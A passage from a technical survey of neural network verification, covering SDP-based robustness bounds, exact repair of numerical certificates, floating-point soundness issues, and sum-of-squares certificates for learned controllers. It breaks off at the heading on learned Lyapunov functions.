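The minimum of pt + (λ/2)t² over t ≥ 0 is −min(p, 0)²/(2λ). The smaller of the two cases is therefore −φᵢ²/(2λ), where

φᵢ = min(cᵢ − gᵢ − λx̂ᵢ, gᵢ + λx̂ᵢ, 0).

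Adding everything up gives the constant

h = −½[λ(ρ² − ‖x̂‖²) + ‖φ‖²/λ].

Every λ > 0 gives a valid bound, so the verifier can optimise λ together with the slopes α. If the ball is centred at zero, the best choice is λ = ‖φ‖/ρ, which gives h = −ρ‖φ‖. Ordinary bound propagation gives −ρ Σ|φᵢ|, which can be √n times as large in magnitude.

A deeper network needs a ball at every layer. A weight matrix W maps a ball of radius ρ into one of radius ρ‖W‖, where ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which W stretches any vector. A ReLU layer never increases distances. Chiu and colleagues compared the resulting bounds with other methods on 200 images per network:

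| Method | Digits, MLP | Digits, ConvSmall | CIFAR-10, ConvLarge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack ceiling | 54% | 84.5% | 72.5% |
| Low-rank SDP | 53% (0.3 h) | Too slow | Too slow |
| SDP-CROWN | 32.5% (2.5 s) | 81.5% (12 s) | 63.5% (73 s) |
| β-CROWN | 36% (302 s) | 16% (257 s) | 5% (289 s) |
| α-CROWN | 1.5% (1.2 s) | 0% (17 s) | 2.5% (47 s) |
| LipSDP | 30.5% (62 s) | 78.5% (0.9 h) | Too slow |
| Product of layer norms | 29% (0.02 s) | 77.5% (0.1 s) | 47.5% (1.2 s) |

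The times are averages per image, except in the last two rows, where one computation covers all images. ConvLarge has about 65,000 neurons and 2.47 million parameters, far more than the low-rank SDP can handle. On the small fully connected network (MLP), the low-rank SDP almost reached the ceiling, while SDP-CROWN was more than 20 points below it. Using one multiplier per layer therefore loses much of the full SDP's accuracy on that network.

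The radius for ConvLarge is 8/255 in Euclidean length, so an attacker could change one colour value of one pixel by eight grey levels, or all 3,072 values by about 0.14 grey levels each. This allows much smaller perturbations than a box that lets every pixel move by 8/255.

The last two methods in the table rely on an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant L. The simplest way to bound L is to multiply the norms ‖W‖ of all the layers. Where LipSDP finished, it raised verified accuracy by at most two points over this product. Splitting the network into two-layer pieces made LipSDP faster, but it still took 1.7 hours on the CIFAR-10 network CNN-A and certified no more images than the product.

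The training of these networks explains part of this. Chiu and colleagues retrained all of them to have a small Lipschitz constant, so the simple product was already a fairly good bound. The retraining also made the networks easier for SDP-CROWN, because its balls grow with the same norms ‖W‖.

### Networks without Lipschitz training

A ball is usually a loose bound on the output of a weight matrix. Suppose W maps a disc of radius 1 to a tilted ellipse that extends 10 units from its center in one direction and 1 unit in the other. The smallest disc containing the ellipse has radius 10, which is ten times too wide in the narrow direction. If the ellipse is tilted at 45 degrees, the original method's axis-aligned ellipses fit no better than the disc. This looseness matters less in networks trained to have a small Lipschitz constant.

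Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, keep the tilted ellipse. They write the allowed inputs of a ReLU layer as z = W(x̂ + Du) + b, where ‖u‖ ≤ 1 and D is a diagonal matrix of axis lengths. The calculation for one layer then works much as before, but each neuron has its own multiplier λᵢ. With ẑ = Wx̂ + b as the centre, it needs a number σ such that

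Σ λᵢ(zᵢ − ẑᵢ)² = uᵀMu ≤ σ whenever ‖u‖ ≤ 1,

where M = DWᵀΛWD and Λ is the diagonal matrix of the λᵢ. The smallest valid σ is the largest eigenvalue of M. Enforcing that condition exactly would require a large semidefinite constraint at every layer. The original SDP-CROWN instead uses σ = ‖WD‖² · max λᵢ, which ignores most of the structure of W.

The new method requires σI − M to be scaled diagonally dominant, the condition behind SDSOS certificates. For some positive numbers lᵢ, σ must satisfy

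σ ≥ Mᵢᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (lⱼ/lᵢ)|Mᵢⱼ| for every i.

The verifier can compute the right-hand side directly and adjust the numbers lᵢ by gradient steps. In a convolutional layer, two inputs interact in M only if some filter covers both, so most entries of M are zero and a GPU can skip them. The new method also optimises the slopes g freely, whereas the original takes them from α-CROWN.

The gains are large on five networks with no Lipschitz training:

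| Network and Euclidean radius | Attack ceiling | SDP-CROWN | Affine-image SDP-CROWN | With branch and bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, normal training, 0.15 | 98% | 42% | 69% | 86.5% |
| Digits, adversarial training, 0.25 | 98.5% | 33% | 90.5% | 96.5% |
| CIFAR-10, normal training, 8/255 | 75.5% | 34.5% | 51.5% | 61.5% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv, 32/255 | 63.5% | 9% | 39.5% | 49% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv4, 32/255 | 53% | 14.5% | 37.5% | 42% |

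Verified accuracy was 17 to 57.5 percentage points higher than with the best earlier method on each network, and 27 to 63.5 points higher with branch and bound. Average time per image ranged from 4 to 25 seconds, or from 7 to 49 seconds with branch and bound. The product of layer norms certified no images on any of the five networks.

ConvLarge was not among these five networks. On its Lipschitz-trained version, the new method certified 66.5% of images in 7.7 seconds each, and 70.5% in 14.3 seconds each with branch and bound. The largest network for which SDP-based bounds come close to the upper limit set by attacks, at 65,000 neurons, therefore still depends on special training. The two CNN-A networks come from work by Dathathri and colleagues, where that architecture has about 10,000 neurons. All these experiments use Euclidean balls. The paper extends the method to other norms, including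 boxes, but does not test them in its main comparison.

### The largest networks and the verification competition

These papers used different hardware, from a laptop to data-centre GPUs, so their times are only loosely comparable. The annual verification competition VNN-COMP removes that problem by running every tool on the same kind of rented machine. It uses standard file formats for networks and properties, and each tool's developers choose its settings (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026). Vorobyov and Ilyushin list α,β-CROWN, which uses bound propagation, as the winner of every edition from 2021 to 2024.

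Memory limits the size of the networks that bound propagation can handle, because the usual software needs all the weights and coefficients on one GPU. Vorobyov and Ilyushin divided them between two GPUs. The largest network they tested had 4,096 inputs and one hidden layer of 262,144 neurons, or about 1.07 billion weights. Splitting both the weights and the coefficients reduced peak memory per GPU from 26.8 GB to 13.5 GB.

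The test measured memory use, and its single hidden layer is an easy case for the bounds. With several pairs of split layers, the software falls back on interval arithmetic for the limits of some neurons, and the errors build up quickly. On a digit classifier in the competition's 256×4 format, the bounds differed by up to 5.6 from those computed on a single GPU. On the 256×6 version, they differed by up to 792, which is far too much to prove anything useful about a score margin.

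Splitting only the weights, and reassembling each layer's weights just before use, leaves the bounds unchanged. It saved 34% to 39% of peak memory on wide networks. With this method, Vorobyov and Ilyushin proved a property of a CIFAR-100 network from the 2024 competition whose weights take up about 95 MB, or roughly 24 million parameters at four bytes each. The proof used α-CROWN without any branching. They also ran a small vision transformer with two blocks and about 75,000 parameters, after fixing several software incompatibilities.

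Splitting the weights saved no memory on the CIFAR-100 network, because the slopes α took up more than 4 GB. α-CROWN stores a separate slope for each neuron, each property and each case of the branch-and-bound search. For a digit classifier with 1.5 MB of weights, the slopes needed about 1.5 GB when the GPU processed 4,096 cases at once. Vorobyov and Ilyushin conclude that the next step is to divide the slopes between GPUs.

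## Turning a numerical solution into a proof

Solvers compute with rounded numbers, so their output meets a certificate's conditions only approximately. Ueda and colleagues found that one result from the commercial solver MOSEK did not satisfy the equality constraints to six decimal places, and MOSEK's settings can also allow slightly negative eigenvalues. A proof needs numbers that satisfy the conditions exactly, so the solver's output needs repair.

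### Safe dual bounds

At level one, part of the repair is automatic. Take the solver's multipliers, set any with the wrong sign to zero, and treat the rest as exact fractions. The network's stored weights are exact binary fractions too, so one can compute γ and S from the multipliers without error. The previous section's identity, in which the score margin is γ + vᵀSv plus terms that are nonnegative on every real run, then holds exactly. Only the condition that S is positive semidefinite can fail. If its smallest eigenvalue is −δ, the margin is still at least γ − δR, where R (written R² there) is an upper limit on ‖v‖², the trace of vvᵀ. This weaker bound has an exact certificate of its own. With I as the identity matrix,

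γ + vᵀSv = (γ − δR) + vᵀ(S + δI)v + δ(R − ‖v‖²).

The last two terms are nonnegative, and δ is the multiplier of the constraint R − ‖v‖² ≥ 0.

Jansson, Chaykin and Keil introduced a repair of this kind for general SDPs. *Improving ADMMs for Solving Doubly Nonnegative Programs through Dual Factorization* (2019) restates their bound, which multiplies the sum of all negative eigenvalues by an upper limit on the largest eigenvalue of an optimal matrix. For networks, the version with the trace never weakens the bound more, because the only nonzero eigenvalue of vvᵀ equals its trace. *SOS-SDP* (2021), an exact solver for a clustering problem, applies such a repair to its bounds because first-order methods cannot reach the precision that would make the raw bounds safe.

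The loss depends on R as much as on δ. If a network has 65,000 variables, all rescaled to lie between −1 and 1, then R = 65,001. An eigenvalue of −10⁻⁶ gives a loss of 0.065, which is enough to lose the proof for an image whose computed margin is 0.05. An eigenvalue of −10⁻⁸ gives a loss of only 0.00065. Dathathri and colleagues reduce the loss further by giving each rescaled variable its own multiplier for the constraint 1 − vᵢ² ≥ 0. The solver can then correct S where necessary, and only the remaining negative eigenvalue affects all the variables equally.

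Without limits on the neurons, R has to come from the weights. Ueda and colleagues prove that the squared outputs of layer i add up to at most T(i), where

T(i+1) = (1 + T(i)) · ‖W‖²_F

and ‖W‖²_F is the sum of the squares of the layer's weights and constants. If this sum is 10 in every layer and T(0) = 1, then T(1) = 20, T(2) = 210 and T(10) is about 2 × 10¹⁰. An eigenvalue of −10⁻⁶ now costs more than 20,000, and the bound is useless.

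δ must also be reliable. *Guaranteed Accuracy for Conic Programming Problems in Vector Lattices* (2007) starts from an approximate eigenvalue decomposition and uses directed rounding to bound every entry of the difference between the original matrix and the matrix rebuilt from the decomposition. By Weyl's theorem, each computed eigenvalue is off by at most the norm of that difference.

*Suboptimality bounds for trace-bounded SDPs* (2024) shows that adding a trace limit to a feasible SDP guarantees strong duality, so repaired bounds can get arbitrarily close to the SDP's optimum. Any loss therefore comes from imperfect multipliers.

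### Rounding to an exact identity

From level two upwards, the multipliers are sums of squares with Gram matrices, and several matrix entries must add up exactly to each coefficient. Helfried Peyrl and Pablo Parrilo described the standard way to achieve this in 2008. They round the entries of the solver's matrix to rational numbers, then project the matrix onto the set of matrices that satisfy the coefficient equations, changing it as little as possible. The projection involves only linear equations with rational coefficients, so the result is also rational.

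For the example F from the introduction, the entries of Q must satisfy 2q₁₂ + q₃₃ = −1. Suppose the solver returns q₁₂ = −1.9998 and q₃₃ = 3.0001. The left side is then −0.9995, which is too large by 0.0005. Because Q is symmetric, q₁₂ appears in it twice, so the projection subtracts a third of the error from each copy of q₁₂ and from q₃₃. The equation then holds exactly. The smallest eigenvalue of Q is about 0.65, so this change is too small to make it negative.

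In general, let ε be the smallest eigenvalue of the solver's matrix, d its distance from the set of exact solutions, and τ the rounding error. The projected matrix is at most √(d² + τ²) away from the solver's matrix, so it is positive semidefinite whenever

d² + τ² ≤ ε².

This fails when ε is zero, as it usually is at the optimal bound. Accepting a slightly lower bound fixes the problem. If the constraints include R − ‖v‖² ≥ 0, lowering the level-one bound by 2δR instead of δR keeps every eigenvalue of the repaired matrix at least δ, which leaves a margin for rounding. At the optimal bound itself, a rational certificate may not exist, because Claus Scheiderer has found polynomials with rational coefficients that are sums of squares over the real numbers but not over the rational ones.

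### Facial reduction

Strict feasibility means that some feasible P has only positive eigenvalues. Without it, good multipliers can become extremely large. Suppose a fast method has shown that a neuron's output a has both limits equal to zero. The constraint (a − l)(u − a) ≥ 0 then becomes −a² ≥ 0, which forces a = 0. To prove a ≤ ε from this constraint, one can use the identity

ε − a = (√ε − a/(2√ε))² + (1/(4ε)) · (−a²).

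The multiplier is 1/(4ε), or 250,000 for ε = 10⁻⁶, and it grows without limit as ε shrinks. This constraint alone gives no certificate for ε = 0, although a ≤ 0 is true. A solver run toward the exact optimum therefore has no finite multipliers to converge to.

Facial reduction removes the cause by shrinking the matrix in the SDP. If every feasible P satisfies Pw = 0 for some fixed vector w, one can rewrite the SDP with a smaller matrix that leaves out the direction w. For the neuron above, this means deleting its row and column. The doubly nonnegative program always needs this step, because each of its linear equations has zero variance and so gives a vector w. Here the reduction is easy to do by hand. One uses the equations to eliminate variables and keeps the nonnegativity conditions as linear inequalities.

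When the vectors w are unknown, finding them requires solving further SDPs. Ueda and colleagues did not try this, because those SDPs can also be numerically unstable and reduction techniques don't always restore strict feasibility in practice. They suggest a method specialised to network structure as future work.

### How depth affects strict feasibility

Ueda and colleagues measured the margin of strict feasibility, the largest λ for which some feasible P has no eigenvalue below λ. They trained ReLU networks with 20 neurons per layer on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), with images shrunk to 5 by 5 pixels. After removing every neuron with an upper limit of zero, they solved 50 instances per dataset at each depth, using an interior-point solver with 512-bit numbers (about 154 decimal digits).

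| Layers | Solved, MNIST | Solved, Fashion-MNIST | Average margin λ, MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98% | 100% | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 4 | 98% | 100% | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 6 | 98% | 98% | 8 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 8 | 98% | 94% | 4 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 10 | 18% | 26% | −4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 12 | 2% | 4% | −8 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 16 | 0% | 0% | −1 × 10⁻⁹ |

Up to eight layers, the margin shrinks by a factor of 12 to 23 with every two layers added. This trend predicts a margin of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ at ten layers, where the computed averages are negative. The true margin cannot be negative, because any real run of the network gives a feasible P whose smallest eigenvalue is zero. The negative averages are therefore numerical errors, and they are larger in magnitude than the predicted margin. Ueda and colleagues conclude that strict feasibility is lost at ten layers, but the margin there may be either zero or positive and too small for an ordinary solver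 to detect.

They prove that two things can cause this. The first is a neuron that is always inactive. If its upper limit is zero, the constraint on its square forces a diagonal entry of P to be zero, and because P is positive semidefinite, it then has a zero eigenvalue. One such neuron is enough, however large the network is. Preprocessing removes the inactive neurons it can identify, but finding all of them is about as hard as verifying the network.

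This proof covers only neurons whose stated limit is zero. The neuron ReLU(x − 2), with x between −1 and 1, is always inactive, but level one still allows it a small positive output, so the relaxation is strictly feasible for every stated limit u > 0. An inactive neuron that preprocessing misses can therefore shrink the margin without removing it.

The second cause is a neuron with small incoming weights. The margin is at most (1 + T(i)) times the sum of the squares of that neuron's incoming weights and constant term. Since T(i) usually grows with depth, this limit gets weaker in deeper layers, so it does not explain the steady decline in the table.

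The margin is small partly because of the limits on the neurons. If a neuron's output lies between l and u, its variance in any feasible P is at most (u − l)²/4, and the smallest eigenvalue of P cannot exceed that variance. A neuron confined to an interval of length 0.001 therefore caps the margin at 2.5 × 10⁻⁷. Tighter limits improve the relaxation but lower this cap.

### Five remedies and their costs

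Ueda and colleagues tried five changes to the SDP on full-size digit images, using an ordinary-precision solver. They counted an instance as solved if the objective values of the SDP and its dual agreed to within 10⁻⁶.

| Method | 8 layers | 10 layers | 12 layers | 16 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raghunathan and colleagues' SDP | 98% | 14% | 0% | 0% |
| Batten and colleagues' layered SDP | 82% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
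| Remove limits on hidden neurons | 100% | 100% | 100% | 66% |
| Let each ReLU equation be off by 0.01 | 100% | 100% | 78% | 24% |
| Allow outputs of a leaky ReLU | 82% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Rescale P by the upper limits | 88% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Rescale the weights | 88% | 8% | 0% | 0% |

Across all networks, including the shallower ones, the two earlier programs left 41% of instances unsolved, and the remedies solved 88% of those. Both forms of rescaling leave the bound unchanged in exact arithmetic, but they barely help. Leaky ReLUs, which have a small positive slope for negative inputs, reduce accuracy only slightly but also help little. Loosening the ReLU equations works better but weakens the bound the most.

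Removing the limits on hidden neurons works best, and Ueda and colleagues found that it loosens the bound only slightly. They conclude that verifiers inherited these limits from linear programming without good reason. That seems too broad, since without these limits Raghunathan and colleagues' SDP left most test images uncertified. Ueda and colleagues also tested only networks with narrow layers, and they measured the loosening only on instances that every method solved, which excludes nearly all the deepest networks.

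It is also unclear why removing the limits works so well. In the 5 by 5 pixel test, it raised the margin about fourfold at eight layers, but at 12 layers the margin was again too small to distinguish from zero. Yet in the full-size test, the solver succeeded on every 12-layer instance. Very large multipliers are a more likely explanation for solver failures than a gap between the SDP and its dual. Ueda and colleagues connect the failures with a possible gap, but their own bound on the trace rules it out.

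One can solve the SDP without the limits and still get the small R that the safe dual bound needs, by using the limits only in the repair. The inequality ‖v‖² ≤ R has to hold only on real runs of the network, not for every P that the SDP allows, so one can compute R from limits that bound propagation has proved separately.

### Certificates with very long coefficients

Some certificates of low degree are too long to write down. Repeated squaring shows how this can happen. Consider the equations

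x₁² = x₂, x₂² = x₃, …, xₙ² = 0.

The equations x₁² = x₂, x₂² = x₃, …, xₙ₋₁² = xₙ, xₙ² = 0 force every variable to be zero, and a level-one sum-of-squares proof can show that x₁ ≤ 0.1. The proof writes 0.1 − x₁ as a sum of squares plus a multiple of each equation. At x₁ = 0.2, with each later variable equal to the square of the one before, 0.1 − x₁ is −0.1 and every equation holds except the last, which is off by 0.2 to the power 2ⁿ. Since squares cannot be negative, the last multiplier times this tiny error must be −0.1 or lower. For n = 10 the multiplier must have at least 715 digits, and each further equation roughly doubles the number of digits.

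O'Donnell's 2017 example from the introduction has the same defect at degree two but has a short proof of degree four. O'Donnell asked whether adding equations that restrict every variable to 0 or 1 would prevent the problem. *On the Bit Complexity of Sum-of-Squares Proofs* (Raghavendra and Weitz, 2017) showed that it would not. The paper gives a system of quadratic equations with such variables and a polynomial that has a degree-two proof, but every proof of degree up to √n has coefficients of doubly exponential size.

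The squaring argument relies on points that nearly satisfy the constraints but are far from any solution. In a ReLU network, as shown earlier, small constraint errors cause only small output errors at any depth, so this mechanism cannot force doubly exponential coefficients. That alone does not prove that short certificates exist.

### Whether the ReLU encoding qualifies for polynomial time

Raghavendra and Weitz give conditions that guarantee short proofs, but the ReLU encoding fails the one that requires a set of solutions at which every inequality holds with a positive margin. In any real run, a neuron outputs either 0 or z, so at least one of the inequalities a ≥ 0 and a ≥ z holds with equality. The encoding also fails Gribling and colleagues' geometric condition, as explained in the introduction. Writing each ReLU equation as two inequalities does not help, because the set of real runs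 still contains no ball.

Their other condition concerns a list of pseudo-moments L. If L assigns zero to the square of a polynomial, or to such a square times one of the inequalities, then that product must follow from the equations within the degree limit. The nonzero eigenvalues of the matrices built from L must also be at least 2^(-p(n)) for some polynomial p. Gribling and colleagues prove that this eigenvalue bound holds automatically if L is feasible and its entries are fractions with polynomially many digits.

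At level one, averaging over a finite set of actual network runs often gives a suitable L. Suppose every neuron can switch sign on the allowed inputs, and no neuron's output is a fixed weighted sum of the inputs, the other outputs and a constant. Then some finite set of runs makes the average of vvᵀ positive definite and every inequality strict on average. The inputs for these runs can be corners of the network's linear regions and points midway between them, so the numbers have polynomially many digits. After adding a ball constraint, the encoding meets the condition, and a computer can find the level-one bound to within a very small error in polynomial time.

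The averaged matrix is also a strictly feasible P, so under these assumptions the margin never reaches zero. It can still shrink exponentially with depth without contradicting the theorem, and ordinary solvers cannot handle margins that small. The argument fails if some neurons never switch, unless one first replaces them with 0 or z, and identifying all of them is hard.

The argument can fail at level two even if every neuron switches between active and inactive. Suppose a₁ = ReLU(x) and a₂ = ReLU(x − 1), with x between −2 and 2. The second neuron is active only when the first is, so a₂(a₁ − x) is zero for every input. The two ReLU equations don't imply this, because they also allow a₁ = 0 and a₂ = x − 1. Adding the equation a₂(a₁ − x) = 0 fixes this case, but a large network could need very many such equations.

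Two papers from 2025 extend the guarantees to other cases. *On the Degree Automatability of Sum-of-Squares Proofs* (Bortolotti, Mastrolilli and Vargas, 2025) gives a criterion for variables with finitely many rational values. Unlike the earlier criterion, it also covers proofs that a system has no solution. It could apply to binary networks, but not directly to neurons with real values. *On the Bit Size of Sum-of-Squares Proofs for Symmetric Formulations* (Bortolotti, Mastrolilli and colleagues, 2025) shows that certain highly symmetric systems have short low-degree proofs if they have any low-degree proof. Trained networks rarely have that much symmetry.

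### The network that actually runs

All these repairs prove a property of the network in real arithmetic, but computers run it in floating point, which rounds after each operation, so the order of operations can change the result. In 32-bit arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 from left to right, but 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) prove in *No Soundness in the Real World* that a verifier can be correct about the real-arithmetic network and wrong about the deployed one. They misled every verifier they tested with networks built to exploit this difference.

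*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) tested a formally verified certifier that uses exact fractions and a Lipschitz bound. On three normally trained image classifiers running in 32-bit arithmetic, a search found false certificates, but only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the usual radii, it found none for the test images. When an adversary chose the weights to amplify rounding errors, the search refuted 0.25% to 7.9% of the certificates at the usual radii, while test accuracy fell by less than two percentage points.

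To exclude such failures, Murray bounds the rounding error layer by layer, over the whole set of allowed inputs. Let D be the largest possible distance between the floating-point and real-arithmetic outputs of one layer, and r the largest possible length of the real-arithmetic outputs. For a ReLU layer with weights W, the next distance is at most

(‖W‖ + κ‖|W|‖) · D + κ‖|W|‖ · r,

plus small terms for the layer's constants and for numbers close to zero. Here |W| contains the absolute values of the weights, and κ is about (n + 1)u for n inputs per neuron, with u = 2⁻²⁴ in 32-bit arithmetic. The first term carries forward the earlier error, and the second adds the new one. For example, suppose every layer has 1,000 inputs per neuron, ‖W‖ = 2 and ‖|W|‖ = 20, and the input has length 10. The bound on the error is then about 0.012 after one layer, 0.05 after two and 0.14 after three.

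A similar calculation for the last layer bounds the error in the score margin. Let E be this bound over the whole input set, and E₀ the bound at the original image. If L is a Lipschitz constant of the margin and ρ the perturbation radius, Murray's corrected check is

computed margin − Lρ − (E₀ + E) > 0.

Both errors appear because the proof starts from a floating-point margin at the original image and ends with one at another input. An SDP certificate bounds the real-arithmetic margin directly, so it needs only the second correction:

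γ − δR − E > 0.

The bound E holds only if each operation rounds to the nearest number in a known format, nothing overflows, and the activation adds no rounding error, which is true of ReLU but not of tanh. The bound covers any order of summation, although Murray's machine-checked proof covers only sequential sums. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) points out that exchange formats such as ONNX leave out many of these details. The few existing studies of this kind therefore verify the code that runs the network.

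The number of certificates lost to the correction depends strongly on the number format. In 32-bit arithmetic, Murray lost few certificates except on CIFAR-10, and recovered most of those by measuring how far the 32-bit outputs were from 64-bit outputs. In 16-bit arithmetic, the unit roundoff u is 2⁻¹¹, so κ is about 0.6 for neurons with 1,000 inputs, and the error bound is too large to certify anything useful.

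## Certifying learned controllers and other dynamical systems

A controller acts repeatedly, and small deviations can add up over thousands of steps, so its certificate has to cover behaviour over time, not just limit a single output. Let x be the state of a system, such as the angle and speed of a pendulum, and let the controller π choose the input u = π(x). In discrete time, the next state is x⁺ = f(x, π(x)). Control engineers look for a function of the state for which an inequality about one step implies a guarantee for every later step.

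### Lyapunov functions and barriers

A Lyapunov function V is zero at the target state, positive everywhere else, and shrinks at every step:

V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x), with κ between 0 and 1.

After t steps, V is at most (1 − κ)ᵗ times its starting value, so the state converges to the target. If the inequality holds on the set where V(x) < c, every trajectory that starts in this set stays in it. The set is then part of the region of attraction, which contains all starting states from which the system converges to the target.

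A barrier certificate proves that a system never enters an unsafe set, using a function h that is nonnegative on the safe states and negative elsewhere. For a continuous-time system whose state changes at rate f, *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gives the condition ∇h · f ≥ −αh on the safe set, for some α > 0. Along a trajectory, h then decays no faster than e^(−αt), so if it starts positive it never reaches zero. The continuous-time Lyapunov condition is ∇V · f ≤ −κV.

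If f and π are polynomials, both conditions are polynomial inequalities. To find V, one fixes its degree, leaves its coefficients unknown and asks for an identity

(1 − κ)V(x) − V(x⁺) = σ₀ + σ₁ · (c − V(x))

in which σ₀ and σ₁ are SOS. One also requires V(x) − ε‖x‖² to be SOS for some small ε > 0, which makes V positive away from the target at zero. The unknown coefficients of σ₁ and V multiply each other, so the search is not an SDP. The usual way round this is to fix σ₁ and solve for V, then fix V and solve for σ₁, and repeat. Each round is an SDP, but the alternation can get stuck at a poor V.

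### A two-state example

Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, use a system with two states, x⁺ = x + 0.1u, and the controller u = −x. The next state is then 0.9x. With V = x₁² + x₂² and κ = 0.1, the certificate is

0.9V(x) − V(x⁺) = 0.9V(x) − 0.81V(x) = (0.3x₁)² + (0.3x₂)².

Here σ₁ is zero, because V decreases on the whole plane. Now suppose the safe states form the square where x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1. The functions hᵢ = 1 − xᵢ² satisfy

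hᵢ(x⁺) = 1 − 0.81xᵢ² = 0.81hᵢ(x) + 0.19,

so they stay nonnegative, and no trajectory leaves the square.

Earlier verifiers checked that V decreases on a box and then certified only the largest set of the form V < c that fits inside it. In the example, this set is the unit disc, with area 3.14, although the whole square, with area 4, is valid. Yang and colleagues instead certify the part of the box where V < c, provided the next state is also in the box. The difference grows with dimension, since the largest ball in a six-dimensional cube fills only 8% of it.

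### Degree, dimension and the largest systems

The SDP has one equation for each monomial in the decrease condition. In discrete time, substituting f into V multiplies their degrees. In continuous time, the degree of ∇V · f is that of V plus that of f, minus one. For cubic dynamics, the numbers of equations are:

| States | V of degree 2, continuous time | V of degree 4, continuous time | V of degree 4, discrete time |
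|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 210 | 924 | 18,564 |
| 12 | 1,820 | 18,564 | 2.7 million |
| 30 | 46,376 | 1.9 million | 11 billion |

The earlier laptop limit of about 20,000 equations allows 12 states with V of degree four in continuous time.

Ahmadi and Majumdar's diagonal-dominance variants of SOS, called DSOS and SDSOS, scaled further. *A Survey of Recent Scalability Improvements for Semidefinite Programming* describes an SDSOS program that balances a model of a humanoid robot on one foot. With 30 states and 14 inputs, the model was too large for standard SOS solvers in 2019. For a simple model of an unmanned vehicle, DSOS and SDSOS programs produced a new collision-avoidance certificate every few milliseconds. Exploiting sparsity also helps if the system consists of loosely connected parts. It made the search for a Lyapunov function up to 80 times faster for sparse linear systems whose largest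 clique had fewer than 15 variables.

### Convergence rates for optimal control

SOS can also limit how well any controller could perform. Suppose a controller pays a running cost q(x, u), discounted at rate β, and let V*(x) be the lowest total cost achievable from state x. If a polynomial V satisfies

q − βV + ∇V · f ≥ 0

for all allowed states and inputs, then along any trajectory e^(−βt)V falls no faster than the discounted cost accumulates. Integrating over time gives V(x) ≤ V*(x). A learned controller whose cost is close to V(x) is therefore close to optimal from that state.

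Level k of the hierarchy finds the V with the highest average over a chosen distribution of starting states. The error is the average of V* − V. Milan Korda, Didier Henrion and Colin Jones proved the first convergence rate for this error, in *Convergence rates of moment-sum-of-squares hierarchies for optimal control problems* (2016). Schlosser, Tacchi and Lazarev (2024), in *Convergence rates for the moment-SoS hierarchy*, improved it under these assumptions:

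- The dynamics and the cost are polynomials.
- Polynomial inequalities describe the allowed states and inputs, which lie in a unit ball and have the origin in their interior.
- V* is differentiable, and its gradient changes at a bounded rate.
- At every state, the set of achievable velocities is convex, and so is the lowest cost as a function of velocity.

If the set of allowed states also has a smooth enough boundary, the rate is polynomial. In the table, m is the number of states plus inputs, Ł is the Łojasiewicz exponent and n is the number of states.

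| Problem | Error bound at level k |
|---|---|
| Optimal control, 2016 | 1/log log k |
| Optimal control, 2024 | 1/log k |
| Optimal control, smooth boundary | k^(−1/(6mŁ)) |
| Exit from a ball | k^(−4s/(n+4)) for every s |

Schlosser and colleagues first approximate V* by a polynomial of degree d, with an error of order 1/d. Under Baldi and Mourrain's degree bound, they then need a level of order d^(6mŁ) to certify it. With six states and two inputs (m = 8) and Ł = 1, halving the third bound therefore multiplies the level by 2⁴⁸, or about 3 × 10¹⁴. The much faster rates of October 2026 cannot simply replace Baldi and Mourrain's bound, because outside the hypercube the constants in those rates depend on the polynomial, which here changes with d.

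The last row comes from a different problem, which Schlosser and Tacchi (2024) solved for the unit ball in *Specialized effective Positivstellensätze for improved convergence rates of the moment-SOS hierarchy*. A state moves under polynomial dynamics with random noise in every direction, and the task is to predict the average of a polynomial over the points where the state leaves the ball. The exact answer is an infinitely differentiable function of the starting state, so the smoothness order s can be arbitrarily large, and the error falls faster than any power of k. The dimension n still matters, because the proof requires s = 5 for n = 6 and s = 8 for n = 12 to reach an error of order 1/k², and the constant in the bound depends on both s and n.

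Schlosser and Tacchi warn that their rate may not carry over to other problems, and optimal control lacks two of the properties they use. The first is smoothness, since V* often has kinks where the best input switches. The second is that the exact solution satisfies its inequalities with equality everywhere. In optimal control, equality holds only for the best input at each state.

### Neural controllers as polynomial constraints

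If π is a neural network, SOS needs a polynomial description of it. One option is the ReLU constraints, with a variable for every neuron. For a planar quadrotor, a drone that moves in a vertical plane, Yang and colleagues' controller takes six states as input and has a single hidden layer of eight neurons. Limiting its two outputs to the allowed thrust takes four more ReLUs, and the sine and cosine of the tilt angle add two variables, for a total of 20 variables. At level two this gives 10,626 equations, which a laptop can handle. It is less certain that the bound would be tight, because the certificate covers a large region in which many neurons can switch sign.

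The other option is to approximate the whole network by a polynomial p with |π(x) − p(x)| ≤ ε. This adds only one variable per input, however large the network is, but it cannot prove convergence all the way to the target. In the two-state example, suppose the controller is −x plus an error of length at most ε. The next state then has length at most 0.9‖x‖ + 0.1ε, which is smaller than ‖x‖ only if ‖x‖ > ε. Sector constraints avoid this problem because they allow no error at z = 0.

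Yang and colleagues' second quadrotor senses its surroundings with six laser rays. The distance along a ray is y/cos(θ − φ), cut off at 0 and 5, where y is the height, θ the tilt and φ the ray's angle. SOS can represent these readings, although Yang and colleagues argue that it cannot handle the system. A distance r satisfies r · cos(θ − φ) = y, which is polynomial in r, y and the sine and cosine of θ, and two ReLUs express the cut-off. But each ray needs three variables for the true reading and three for the reading the controller expects, and the resulting 36 variables exceed the 24 that a laptop can handle at level two.

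### Learned Lyapunov functions

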